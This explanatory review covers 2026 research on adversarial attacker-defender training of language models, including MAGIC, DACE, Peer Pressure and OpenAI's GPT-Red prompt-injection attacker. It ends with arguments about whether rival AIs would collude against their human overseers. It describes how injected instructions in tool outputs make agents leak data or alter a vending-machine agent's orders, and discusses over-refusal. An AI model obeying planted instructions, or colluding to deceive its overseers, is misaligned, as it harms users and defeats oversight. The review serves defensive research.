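The main test combined resistance to two adaptive attacks, PAIR and GCG, with willingness to answer harmless but sensitive requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the results were:

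| Training reward | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safe answers only | 0.892 |
| Opposed rewards, added together | 0.910 |
| Opposed rewards, kept separate | 0.930 |

SEAR-1.5B also did best when Kim and Kumar replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text from another model. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers then averaged a safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the model trained only on safe answers and 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size. Its training method also gave the highest average score of the three on mathematics, science and reading tests.

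A drawback of the method is that SEAR-1.5B's reasoning can contain the harmful material that its answer leaves out, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users.

### How much the opposition contributes

A balance between safety and helpfulness doesn't require opposed rewards, since WaltzRL improved both with two agents that share a reward. However, all four designs reward the model for answering harmless requests. That reward defines the right balance, much as real images define the target for a GAN. An attacker can help enforce that balance only if it is good at finding requests that the model wrongly refuses. Llama's attackers apparently weren't good at this, so more training against them produced more refusals.

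Some of the experiments come close to measuring what opposition adds. Kim and Kumar trained the same starting model on the same data with and without the opposed reward for reasoning, and the combined score was 0.930 with it and 0.892 without it. In AdvGame, letting the attacker improve halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks but hardly affected HarmBench results. These gains are real, but changes to the judge and to model averaging had larger effects in AdvGame. In Kim and Kumar's study, the same two rewards made harmful reasoning grow out of control, shrink or stay under control, depending on how they were applied.

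The four designs can't be ranked from the published figures. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 67.5 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks in tests by Liu and colleagues, 58.6 per cent in tests by Paulus and colleagues, and 39.0 per cent in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The model and the benchmark were the same, so the gap must come from how each team ran or judged the test. It is larger than many of the improvements the teams report. Measurements of over-refusal also differ. Self-RedTeam's version of Llama answered 93.6 per cent of benign jailbreak-like requests in its developers' tests, but 72.8 per cent in tests by Paulus and colleagues, who had trained their own copy from the public code.

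The direct comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam cannot isolate the effect of opposed rewards, because the two methods also differ in weight sharing, judge and training algorithm. To isolate it, researchers would need to keep the models, data, judge and computing budget fixed and vary only the second learner's reward, from the exact opposite of the first learner's reward to the same reward. They would then need to attack every resulting model with new opponents.

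## Attackers that repeat themselves and defenders that forget

Attackers and defenders change throughout training, so testing only the finished defender can miss problems that built up earlier. An attacker may find a few tricks that work and stop looking for others. A defender may learn to stop the latest attacks while losing its resistance to earlier ones. Several 2026 studies measured these problems and tried to prevent them. Some also examined how to tell real progress from luck or from success against an opponent that has stopped improving.

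### MAGIC: two models that take turns

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker (the expanding side) and the defender (the restraining side). They argue that opposite goals pull a single set of weights in conflicting directions.

Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples of rewritten requests. Training then alternates between two stages:

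1. Freeze the attacker. It writes one prompt for each seed request, the defender answers several times, and training makes the best-scoring answers more likely.
2. Freeze the defender. The attacker writes several versions of each seed, and training makes the versions that the defender handled worst more likely.

As in Self-RedTeam, the two roles earn opposite rewards for each exchange. The attacker also earns one for correct formatting.

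Because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called *subgame perfect*, in which the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. As in Self-RedTeam's proof, the defender can always refuse and, by assumption, score at least 0. But Wen and colleagues' guarantee covers every answer the defender might give, not just the average score for each prompt.

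Training may not reach this equilibrium, because the defender learns only from prompts the attacker generates. If the attacker keeps generating the same few kinds of prompt, the defender gets no training on other kinds.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, repeats MAGIC's results for comparison. WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70 per cent of the time before MAGIC training and 20 per cent after it, compared with 44 per cent for Self-RedTeam. The MAGIC-trained defender still answered 97 per cent of benign requests that resembled jailbreaks.

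MAGIC's attacker did less well. Yu and colleagues tested it on four models it hadn't trained against. After 150 training steps it succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an untrained attacker, but after 300 steps it succeeded only 14 per cent of the time.

### Defining collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues blame two failures for problems in this kind of training. The first is *strategy collapse*, in which the attacker relies on a few kinds of attack, much as a GAN generator can produce only a few kinds of image. To measure it, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories, such as privacy and elections, by 10 styles of rewriting. The attacker's variety is the entropy of its attacks over the 120 cells, divided by the highest possible entropy:

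variety = −(sum of p log p over all cells) / log 120

Here p is the share of attacks in a cell. Variety is 1 if the attacks cover all cells equally and 0 if they all fall in one. The attacker has collapsed if variety is below a chosen threshold and a few cells hold most of the attacks.

An attacker that spreads its attacks evenly over 6 of the grid's 120 cells has a variety of log 6 / log 120, or about 0.37. With 60 cells its variety is 0.86, so an attacker can abandon half the grid and lose only 0.14.

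The second failure is *adversarial forgetting*. Take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step t₀ and replay them against the defender at a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

A positive F means the defender has become more vulnerable to those attacks. If they succeeded 30 per cent of the time at step 100 and 45 per cent at step 300, F is 0.15.

This statistic can miss forgetting. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time at step 100, 5 per cent at step 200 and 40 per cent at step 300. The defender has lost much of what it learned, but F(100, 300) is −0.2 because the defender is still better than it was at step 100.

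Yu and colleagues argue that the two failures make each other worse, because a collapsed attacker produces a narrowly trained defender, which pushes the attacker back towards the same attacks. The second step makes sense if the attacker has stopped trying other attacks, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Otherwise, the attacker should earn rewards for exploiting the defender's other weaknesses.

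### Rewarding neglected attacks and replaying old ones

DACE adds a remedy for each failure. The first is a *coverage reward* for attacks in neglected cells. An archive stores successful attacks, and the reward for a new attack is:

coverage reward = (rise in the archive's entropy from this attack) / (largest rise that any single attack could cause)

The reward is 0 if a new attack would lower the archive's entropy. Suppose the archive holds 80 attacks in one cell and 20 in another. A new attack earns 1 if it lands in an empty cell, about 0.21 in the cell with 20, and 0 in the cell with 80. Dividing the rise in entropy by the largest possible rise keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows.

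The attacker gets the full coverage reward if its attack succeeds and half if it fails, so an attacker that loses every contest can still learn something. This should make disengagement less likely. In tests on HarmBench, DACE's attackers beat defenders from the same stage of training only 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the time. But against the four unfamiliar models, the attacker's success rate rose from 63 per cent at step 150 to 68 per cent at step 300.

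The attacker labels each of its attacks with a cell, so it could earn reward by mislabelling them. Yu and colleagues checked 4,000 attacks at each of three stages with a separate classifier, which agreed with at least 94 per cent of the labels each time.

The second remedy is a *replay pool*. For every 64 new attacks, the defender also trains on 32 from the archive. DACE estimates how dangerous each archived attack still is:

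estimated threat = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

A new entry has one success, so its estimate is 2/3. The estimate falls to 1/2 if the defender resists the attack once, and to 2/5 if it resists twice. DACE drops the attack after the second refusal, when the attack has more than two recorded results and an estimate below 0.45, so one lucky refusal can't remove a dangerous attack.

DACE also multiplies the old counts by 0.9 each round (ignored in this example), because the defender has changed since those results. To choose attacks for replay, it draws a random value for each one from the range its record makes plausible and takes the highest. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but also retests some for which there is little evidence.

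### What each remedy contributed

Yu and colleagues removed parts of DACE one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The "old attacks" column shows how often attacks archived around step 100 succeeded against the same run's final defender.

| Version | Grid cells in the archive | Old attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
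| No replay pool | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| No initial training for the attacker | 95.0% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

Without the coverage reward, the attacker collapsed to a narrow range of attacks, and the archive's entropy equalled that of attacks spread evenly over just 12 cells. The defender still forgot little. Removing the replay pool left the attacker varied but made the defender much more vulnerable to old attacks. Each failure can therefore occur largely without the other, and these tests don't show that the two make each other worse.

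The remedies worked better together. Adding the replay pool to MAGIC lowered the WildJailbreak success rate by only 2 points, from 19.8 to 17.8 per cent, while removing it from full DACE raised the rate by 9 points. Replaying old attacks apparently helps more when the archive contains many kinds of attack.

Each of these versions was trained only once. Over three runs, MAGIC's rate ranged from 18.1 to 21.2 per cent and DACE's from 6.2 to 7.6 per cent. The 2-point gain could therefore be noise, but the gap between the two full methods is not. The old-attack test favours versions with a replay pool, because their defenders trained on samples from the same archive. Replay also adds about 50 per cent more answers to each defender step, so part of its benefit may come from extra training.

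The entropy measure doesn't clearly separate the two attackers. In the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacks covered 46 per cent of the grid and DACE's covered 88 per cent, but their entropy scores were 0.71 and 0.72. DACE's attacker visited many more cells, but most of its attacks fell in a minority of them.

### When the training judge also marks the test

The WildJailbreak figures so far come from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that also supplied the reward for MAGIC and DACE. Yu and colleagues had two other judges score the same Qwen defenders. The table shows successful WildJailbreak attacks.

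| Defender | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

DACE's near-perfect score disappears when either independent judge scores it, and under GPT-4o its lead over MAGIC on this test is only half a point. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest figures are an artefact of the training judge. The ranking is more reliable, because DACE beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons across two base models, six measures of attack success and both independent judges.

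DACE's gain is clearer against adaptive attacks, again with GPT-4o as judge. PAIR succeeded against DACE's Qwen defender 18 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent against MAGIC's and 32 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. The strongest automated attack in the comparison succeeded 43 per cent of the time against DACE's defender, 55 per cent against MAGIC's and 67 per cent against Self-RedTeam's.

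DACE's grid describes single prompts, so covering every cell still leaves DACE's defender vulnerable to multi-turn attacks such as X-Teaming. That attack broke the defender on 79 per cent of harmful requests, down from 95 per cent for the original model.

### Giving the attacker a head start

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train the attacker first to keep the defender from dominating early on. The attacker learns to write single prompts and then to conduct whole conversations against a frozen model. The defender starts to learn only after that, with the two models taking turns. Models without safety training didn't automatically make good attackers, so the attacker also needs practice.

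Bullwinkel and colleagues also try to stop one reward from dominating another within each model. The attacker, for example, earns separate scores for the harm in the defender's answer and for the quality of its own prompt. If one score varies between 0 and 1 and the other only between 0.45 and 0.55, the first will determine almost every update. Their method therefore puts the scores on a common scale before adding them.

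The resulting defenders were about as safe as those from earlier methods and kept their general abilities. But the attacks still became less varied during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this didn't help. DACE, which uses the same family of learning algorithms, kept its attacks spread over the grid, perhaps because it rewards variety directly.

The harm from skipping such preparation is clearest in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trains attackers to write changes to computer programs that hide a known type of security weakness, and reviewers to spot those changes. Software runs each changed program in isolation to check that it works and that the weakness is real. An attacker gets no reward if either check fails, even if the change fools the reviewers.

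Both sides normally start with supervised training on public examples. When Pahwa and colleagues left it out, only 6 per cent of the attackers' changes passed the checks, compared with 70 per cent with it. Most contests then gave both sides a score of zero, so neither could learn. The reviewer's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe changes, ended at 54.2 per cent on unfamiliar programs, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Supervised training alone reached 59.3 per cent.

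In DACE, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more than four times as often against the defender when the attacker had no initial training. Yu and colleagues explain that a weaker, more erratic attacker gave the defender easier practice. That defender also scored slightly higher on a test of general helpfulness, probably because the easier practice made it less cautious.

### Testing against more than the current partner

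In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) use opponents from several separate games so that a detector doesn't just learn one partner's habits. Their agents simulate accounts in state-sponsored influence campaigns. A detector reads an account's posts one by one and decides whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching.

They ran ten games. In nine, the agents differed in their starting behaviour and in whether they earned reward for evading detection, attracting engagement or both. In the tenth, the agent was a fixed imitation of real accounts. During training, each side sometimes faced older versions of the other, which protects against forgetting.

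Tian and Rizoiu then had the agents from each of the ten games play against the detectors from all ten, a method called *cross-play*. They ranked the agents by how often they escaped detection and trained one new detector on them, from easiest to hardest. The new detector missed 65 per cent fewer adaptive agents than a detector trained only on archived campaigns, with a similar rate of false alarms. On state actors absent from its training data, its F₁ score, which combines missed accounts and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained on archives.

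The agents' two goals also conflicted. Agents that learned to seek engagement became easier to catch, because they picked up habits that had given away real campaigns. Part of the restraint on these agents therefore came from this conflict.

Cross-play shows whether a detector depends on one partner, but all the opponents come from the same training process. An opponent trained separately would be a harder test.

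Because a rising reward can simply mean that the opponent has stalled, Pahwa and colleagues used three other comparisons in their main experiment:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Attackers against the original reviewer | Evasion rose from 19% to 37% |
| Reviewers against the original attacker | Balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89% |
| Attackers against the current reviewers | Evasion averaged 14%, with no significant trend |

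The third result alone could mean that both sides had stopped learning. The first two show that both were improving at a similar pace.

Reviewers also did better when the attacker they trained against kept learning. On unfamiliar programs, a reviewer trained against a frozen attacker reached 60.8 per cent, only slightly above the 59.3 per cent from supervised training. A reviewer trained against a single learning attacker reached 61.4 per cent, and one from the full method, with four attackers and four reviewers, reached 64.8 per cent.

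A population of models doesn't stay varied on its own. The full method used by Pahwa and colleagues rewards variety and periodically replaces one of the weakest and least varied models on each side. A training run collapsed when, for example, the reviewer approved everything or the attackers used a single strategy. This happened in 1 of 12 runs with the full method, and in 5 of 12 without the replacements and the reward for variety.

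They also applied the method to jailbreaks and tested whether the final defender had forgotten how to resist earlier attackers. The attacker from a quarter of the way through training succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time, the one from halfway through 6.4 per cent, and the final one 9.3 per cent. The defender had apparently kept its resistance to older attackers while learning to handle newer ones.

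### An arms race that could be chance

Pahwa and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they froze both models' weights, so the models could adapt only by adding and deleting written lessons in their prompts. Over 36 rounds, the attacker submitted 20 changes with a real weakness, and 9 got past the reviewer. The table divides the rounds into six equal periods.

| Rounds | Weaknesses submitted | Weaknesses missed | Evasion rate |
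|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 7–12 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 13–18 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 19–24 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 25–30 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 31–36 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

An attacker that never adapted and always had a 45 per cent chance of success could have produced this pattern, even though it looks like an arms race in which the reviewer improves, the attacker finds a way round it, and the reviewer catches up. Such an attacker would fail three times in a row 17 per cent of the time (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). When Pahwa and colleagues grouped the rounds into three longer periods, the evasion rates were 33, 71 and 29 per cent. In simulations, an attacker with a constant success rate produced differences at least this large 28 per cent of the time.

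This result applies only to the small experiment. The trained models improved against frozen opponents, which a constant success rate can't explain.

Random variation can also look like cycling. In the main experiment, Pahwa and colleagues considered counting pairs of reviewers in which each did better than the other against some attackers. They rejected this measure because chance alone would produce that pattern in about 14 of the 15 pairs.

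## GPT-Red: attacker and defenders trained at the scale of a production model

A training run for Self-RedTeam, a forerunner of this design, took only a few hours on four processors. In July 2026 OpenAI described a far larger version, whose attacker, GPT-Red, trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

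GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into the text an AI system reads so that the system acts against the wishes of its developer or user. The attacker either types the instructions into the chat (a *direct* injection) or puts them in an email, web page or file that the system opens while doing a job for someone else (an *indirect* injection).

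GPT-Red is the expanding side, and the models it attacks are the restraining side. Training made GPT-Red a strong attacker, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists most of them. But OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 and GPT-Red together, and most of the evidence on how the two sides shaped each other comes from smaller experiments.

### One round of training

Attacker and defenders all start as models that can already reason at length before they answer. Each round then has seven steps:

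1. The training software draws a task, with its files and conversation so far, and a defender to work on it.
2. It picks a point where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool such as a search engine, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before it submits one, and the software discards these trial runs.
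4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
5. The software inserts a valid attack, and the defender resumes the task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and finished its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules in step 4 keep the contest realistic. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the tool itself or the user's standing instructions. Without such limits, it could win by editing parts of the task that no real attacker controls. The limit on the adversary's force served the same purpose for the simulated robots. Some rules also prevent the attacker from making the task impossible. If it replaces an image, for example, the new one must still contain the facts that the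 defender needs.

### Why refusing earns the defender nothing

In most attacker–defender training, refusal is a safe reply to anything suspicious. Here the attack arrives in the middle of a legitimate job, and the defender earns its reward only by completing that job. Suppose each side can earn 1 point:

| What the defender does | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planted instruction and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
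| Ignores the planted instruction but gives up on the task | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the planted instruction | 1 | 0 |

A defender that gave up whenever a document looked odd would resist every attack but score 0, while one that obeyed a tenth of the attacks and otherwise finished the task would average 0.9. The game is general-sum because both sides score 0 when the defender abandons the task. The attacker therefore has no reason to settle for confusing the defender. AdvGame's attacker had a similar incentive.

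Wallace and colleagues say the rewards are usually asymmetric but don't give their sizes, which affect how the defender behaves. With the scores above, the defender loses as much by giving up as by obeying the attacker, so when it can't tell whether an instruction is genuine, it does better to guess than to give up. A larger penalty for obeying the attacker would make it more cautious.

This safeguard works only when there is a task to finish. Some of the direct injection tasks ask the defender to keep a PIN secret, which it can do by saying nothing. The training also includes some jailbreaks, where a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. A flat refusal gets the lowest score, so the pressure to stay helpful has to come from other training.

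### Attack and defence over time

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in smaller experiments on direct injections. A high-priority message set a rule, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make the defender break it. The attacker started as an internal model built to help without refusing, and the defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

The success rate of attacks rose each time the attacker found a new weakness and fell each time the defender learned to resist. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and some of the more complex ones appeared only later.

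The same curve could come from two learners that were cycling, with the attacker returning to old tricks that the defender had forgotten. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested checkpoints (saved copies) of the attacker from different stages of training against earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defender checkpoints. If the attacker had been cycling, it would have become less effective against some of the older defenders.

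The defender also improved, with its resistance to direct injections outside its training data rising fairly steadily during the run. The researchers call the training "healthy and stable", which here means that neither side dominated and both kept learning, not that the pair settled at an equilibrium.

They also compared three attackers as training partners. Two were language models with fixed weights, one of which could test its drafts on the defender. The third learned during training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is good evidence for using a trained attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker must keep learning while the defender does. Testing that would require a fourth partner, an attacker that trains first and then stops. GPT-5.6 was trained against this kind of attacker.

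When only the attacker was trained, it did better against the defender it had trained against but worse against other defenders, and it was more likely to rely on a few kinds of attack. Self-RedTeam's attacker had narrowed in the same way when its defender was frozen.

### Several defenders instead of one

In preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which DACE's developers call strategy collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders helped keep the attacks varied, especially when each defender was highly resistant to different types of attack.

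Against one defender, an attacker needs only one trick that works. If it instead meets nine defenders equally often, each with a different weakness, a trick that beats only one of them succeeds in 11 per cent of rounds. An attacker that works out which weakness it is facing could succeed in nearly all of them. The trial runs in step 3 make this possible, because the attacker can see how its opponent reacts before it commits to an attack. The population of defenders has to be varied as well as large, since one trick would still be enough if all nine shared a weakness.

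Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders. They then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to suit its attacks to its target.

All nine defenders in that test were frozen, so varied opponents can lead to varied attacks even when none of the opponents is learning. The attackers in the earlier runs may have been narrow more because they had only one target than because that target was fixed. The published experiments don't separate the two causes.

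### Which models were learning in the final run

The published accounts of the full-scale run don't fully establish whether the defenders were learning during it. The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), both describe defenders that trained at the same time as GPT-Red. But the paper's detailed account of the final run lists the defenders as "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5, and doesn't mention any updates to them. Both descriptions would be right if copies of past models continued to learn during the run. Neither gives the number that did, or rules out that some stayed frozen.

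OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red had finished training. Only GPT-5.6 was learning from then on, so the rise and fall seen in the smaller experiments can't describe how it became robust.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training included some of OpenAI's ordinary tasks so that it would keep skills such as following instructions. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, which keeps the attacking skill out of the models customers use.

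Over a longer period the attacker and defenders do take turns. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to develop automated attacks on the company's browser agent. Precursors of GPT-Red supplied attacks for each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against the models that had learned from its precursors. This resembles the alternating updates of the xy game, except that each turn takes weeks or months and produces a commercial release.

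### What GPT-5.6 resists

GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks along with a wide range of other tasks. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of the attacks by how often they worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software using files and tools.

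The main results count different things, so the table gives the unit for each. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, indirect injections | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | 84% (human testers: 13%) |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, same setting | Attempts that succeeded | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections | Attempts that succeeded | About 0.05% |
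| Attacks, datasets and areas held back from GPT-5.6's training | Average success rate of the defender | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The indirect tests use OpenAI's copy of that competition, with scenarios that differ from those in GPT-Red's training. The first two rows are not directly comparable, because the 84 per cent is a share of scenarios and the figure under 4 per cent is a share of attempts. An attacker that needs 20 tries to break into each scenario would score 100 per cent on the first measure and 5 per cent on the second.

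Part of GPT-Red's lead over human testers comes from being able to test drafts of its attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write its attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces.

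Two other tests suggest that GPT-Red's skill carries over to unfamiliar systems. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

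GPT-5.6 did worst on the held-back sets. Even after training, it failed in at least 11 per cent of cases on every set and in nearly half on the hardest. Some of these failures may be grading errors, and the sets are deliberately hard, since they include the attacks that had worked best before. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports similar results from OpenAI, in which some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23 per cent against GPT-5.6.

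It is harder to judge how much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red. The tests compare successive releases, which differ in many ways, rather than two copies of GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement also began earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that scores on an older set of injections through search and other tools rose from 42 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 91 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One result does suggest that GPT-Red's line of attackers helped. A precursor to GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct injection, and in a test of such attacks the defender's success rate rose from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, which was not trained using these attackers, to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

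### Whether GPT-5.6 refuses more

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more or doing less. It tested for both, and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. But neither the announcement nor the paper gives refusal rates, although Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among their measurements.

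The missing numbers matter because a model can pass one over-refusal test and fail another, as a version of Self-RedTeam's Llama defender did. For a model that works with outside documents, the most relevant test would contain genuine instructions that look like planted ones, such as the set-up steps in a software project. The reward for finishing the task should discourage the model from treating these instructions as attacks, but published figures would be better evidence.

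OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) offers some indirect support. It covers a model whose training continued the GPT-Red approach. On a chart of safety against helpfulness, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra differs from those models in much more than its training against attackers, so the chart shows only that such training is compatible with fewer refusals.

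Customers may also encounter refusals that don't come from the model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol runs behind separate cybersecurity filters, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these filters can interfere with harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Tests with other attackers

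Most of these results come from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacker whose attacks it was trained on. GPT-Red can adjust its attack during a test, but its weights date from before GPT-5.6 existed. A strictly fresh opponent would be trained against the finished GPT-5.6. Training new attackers made a difference with KataGo, which kept losing to them.

OpenAI has in effect run that test on its earlier models. GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had all learned from precursors of GPT-Red. Each release in the GPT-5 series was harder to break than the one before, but when GPT-Red trained against past models, it still found working attacks on every earlier model in the series. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

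In August OpenAI published separate figures for indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at such rates, a good number of attacks will succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance, an attacker would have a 44 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. OpenAI's tests also leave out the additional safeguards around its products, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

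Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested repeated attempts directly, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions that covered coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. This is the best outside evidence among these results because the attacks did not come from GPT-Red. However, Gray Swan ran the test in collaboration with OpenAI and did not train a new attacker against either model.

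The improvement looks smaller on Gray Swan's test than on OpenAI's own. Against OpenAI's automated attacker, the share of indirect attempts that succeeded fell from 3.77 per cent for Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks the drop was about threefold. Gray Swan counts any success in 15 tries, but this explains little of the difference, since 15 independent attempts at OpenAI's rates would still give a fourteenfold drop. A more likely explanation is that training against one family of attackers helps most against that family. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model's training may not account for the whole threefold drop.

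GPT-5.6's robustness was also narrower than the injection results suggest. OpenAI found that Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is still weak at attacks that use multi-turn conversation or images. Human testers still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of the testers' attacks and asks for every variation. If an attacker is weak at some kinds of attack, the defender trained against it can be left vulnerable to them, as with Llama in AdvGame.

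Astra did improve on jailbreaks, beating earlier models on two of OpenAI's tests. The first used fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. In the second, the attackers adapted over several turns and were quite different from those used in training. The comparison in the first test is unfair to the earlier models, because OpenAI's attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models.

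## Whether opposed AIs could restrain each other once they are powerful

OpenAI could check whether GPT-Red's attacks had worked, and it could retrain or discard any model in the contest. Some writers on AI risk hope that opposed AIs could also help when the AIs are so capable that people can't judge their work unaided. Nobody has tested this. The debate relies mostly on arguments about incentives, with a little evidence from current models.

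### Checks and balances

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky calls the idea of having AIs restrain each other "AI checks and balances". One AI might learn to give whatever answers people rate highly, including misleading ones. A second AI, the auditor, would be rewarded for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. The first AI is the expanding side and the auditor is the restraining side. Neither has to be safe on its own if the arrangement makes each expose or limit the other.

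Karnofsky gives several reasons why this might work. An auditor may notice deceptions that people would miss, and *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky's fuller account, points out that it needs only the same unusual abilities as the AI it checks. The auditor's reward also gives it less reason to keep secrets. An AI with ambitions of its own might stay quiet about a flaw in a computer system until it could use it, but an AI rewarded only for reporting flaws does better to report it at once, especially if a competitor might report it first. The check doesn't have to be perfect, since even a small rise in the chance of exposure could make deception much less worthwhile.

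The case is even stronger if the two AIs' goals are exact opposites. Any agreement that helped one would hurt the other, so they would have nothing to gain by conspiring.

Karnofsky also says the plan could fail if the AIs coordinate against people, or if their arguments become too hard for people to judge, just as an eight-year-old would struggle to decide which of two adults was lying.

### Why rivals might cooperate

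Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently capable AIs would coordinate even if their goals differed. In one example, one AI designs a technology and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer can offer the checker half the universe in return for its approval, and each would rather have half than none. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs could go further and merge into a single agent that combines their goals.

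In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight each other, and can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

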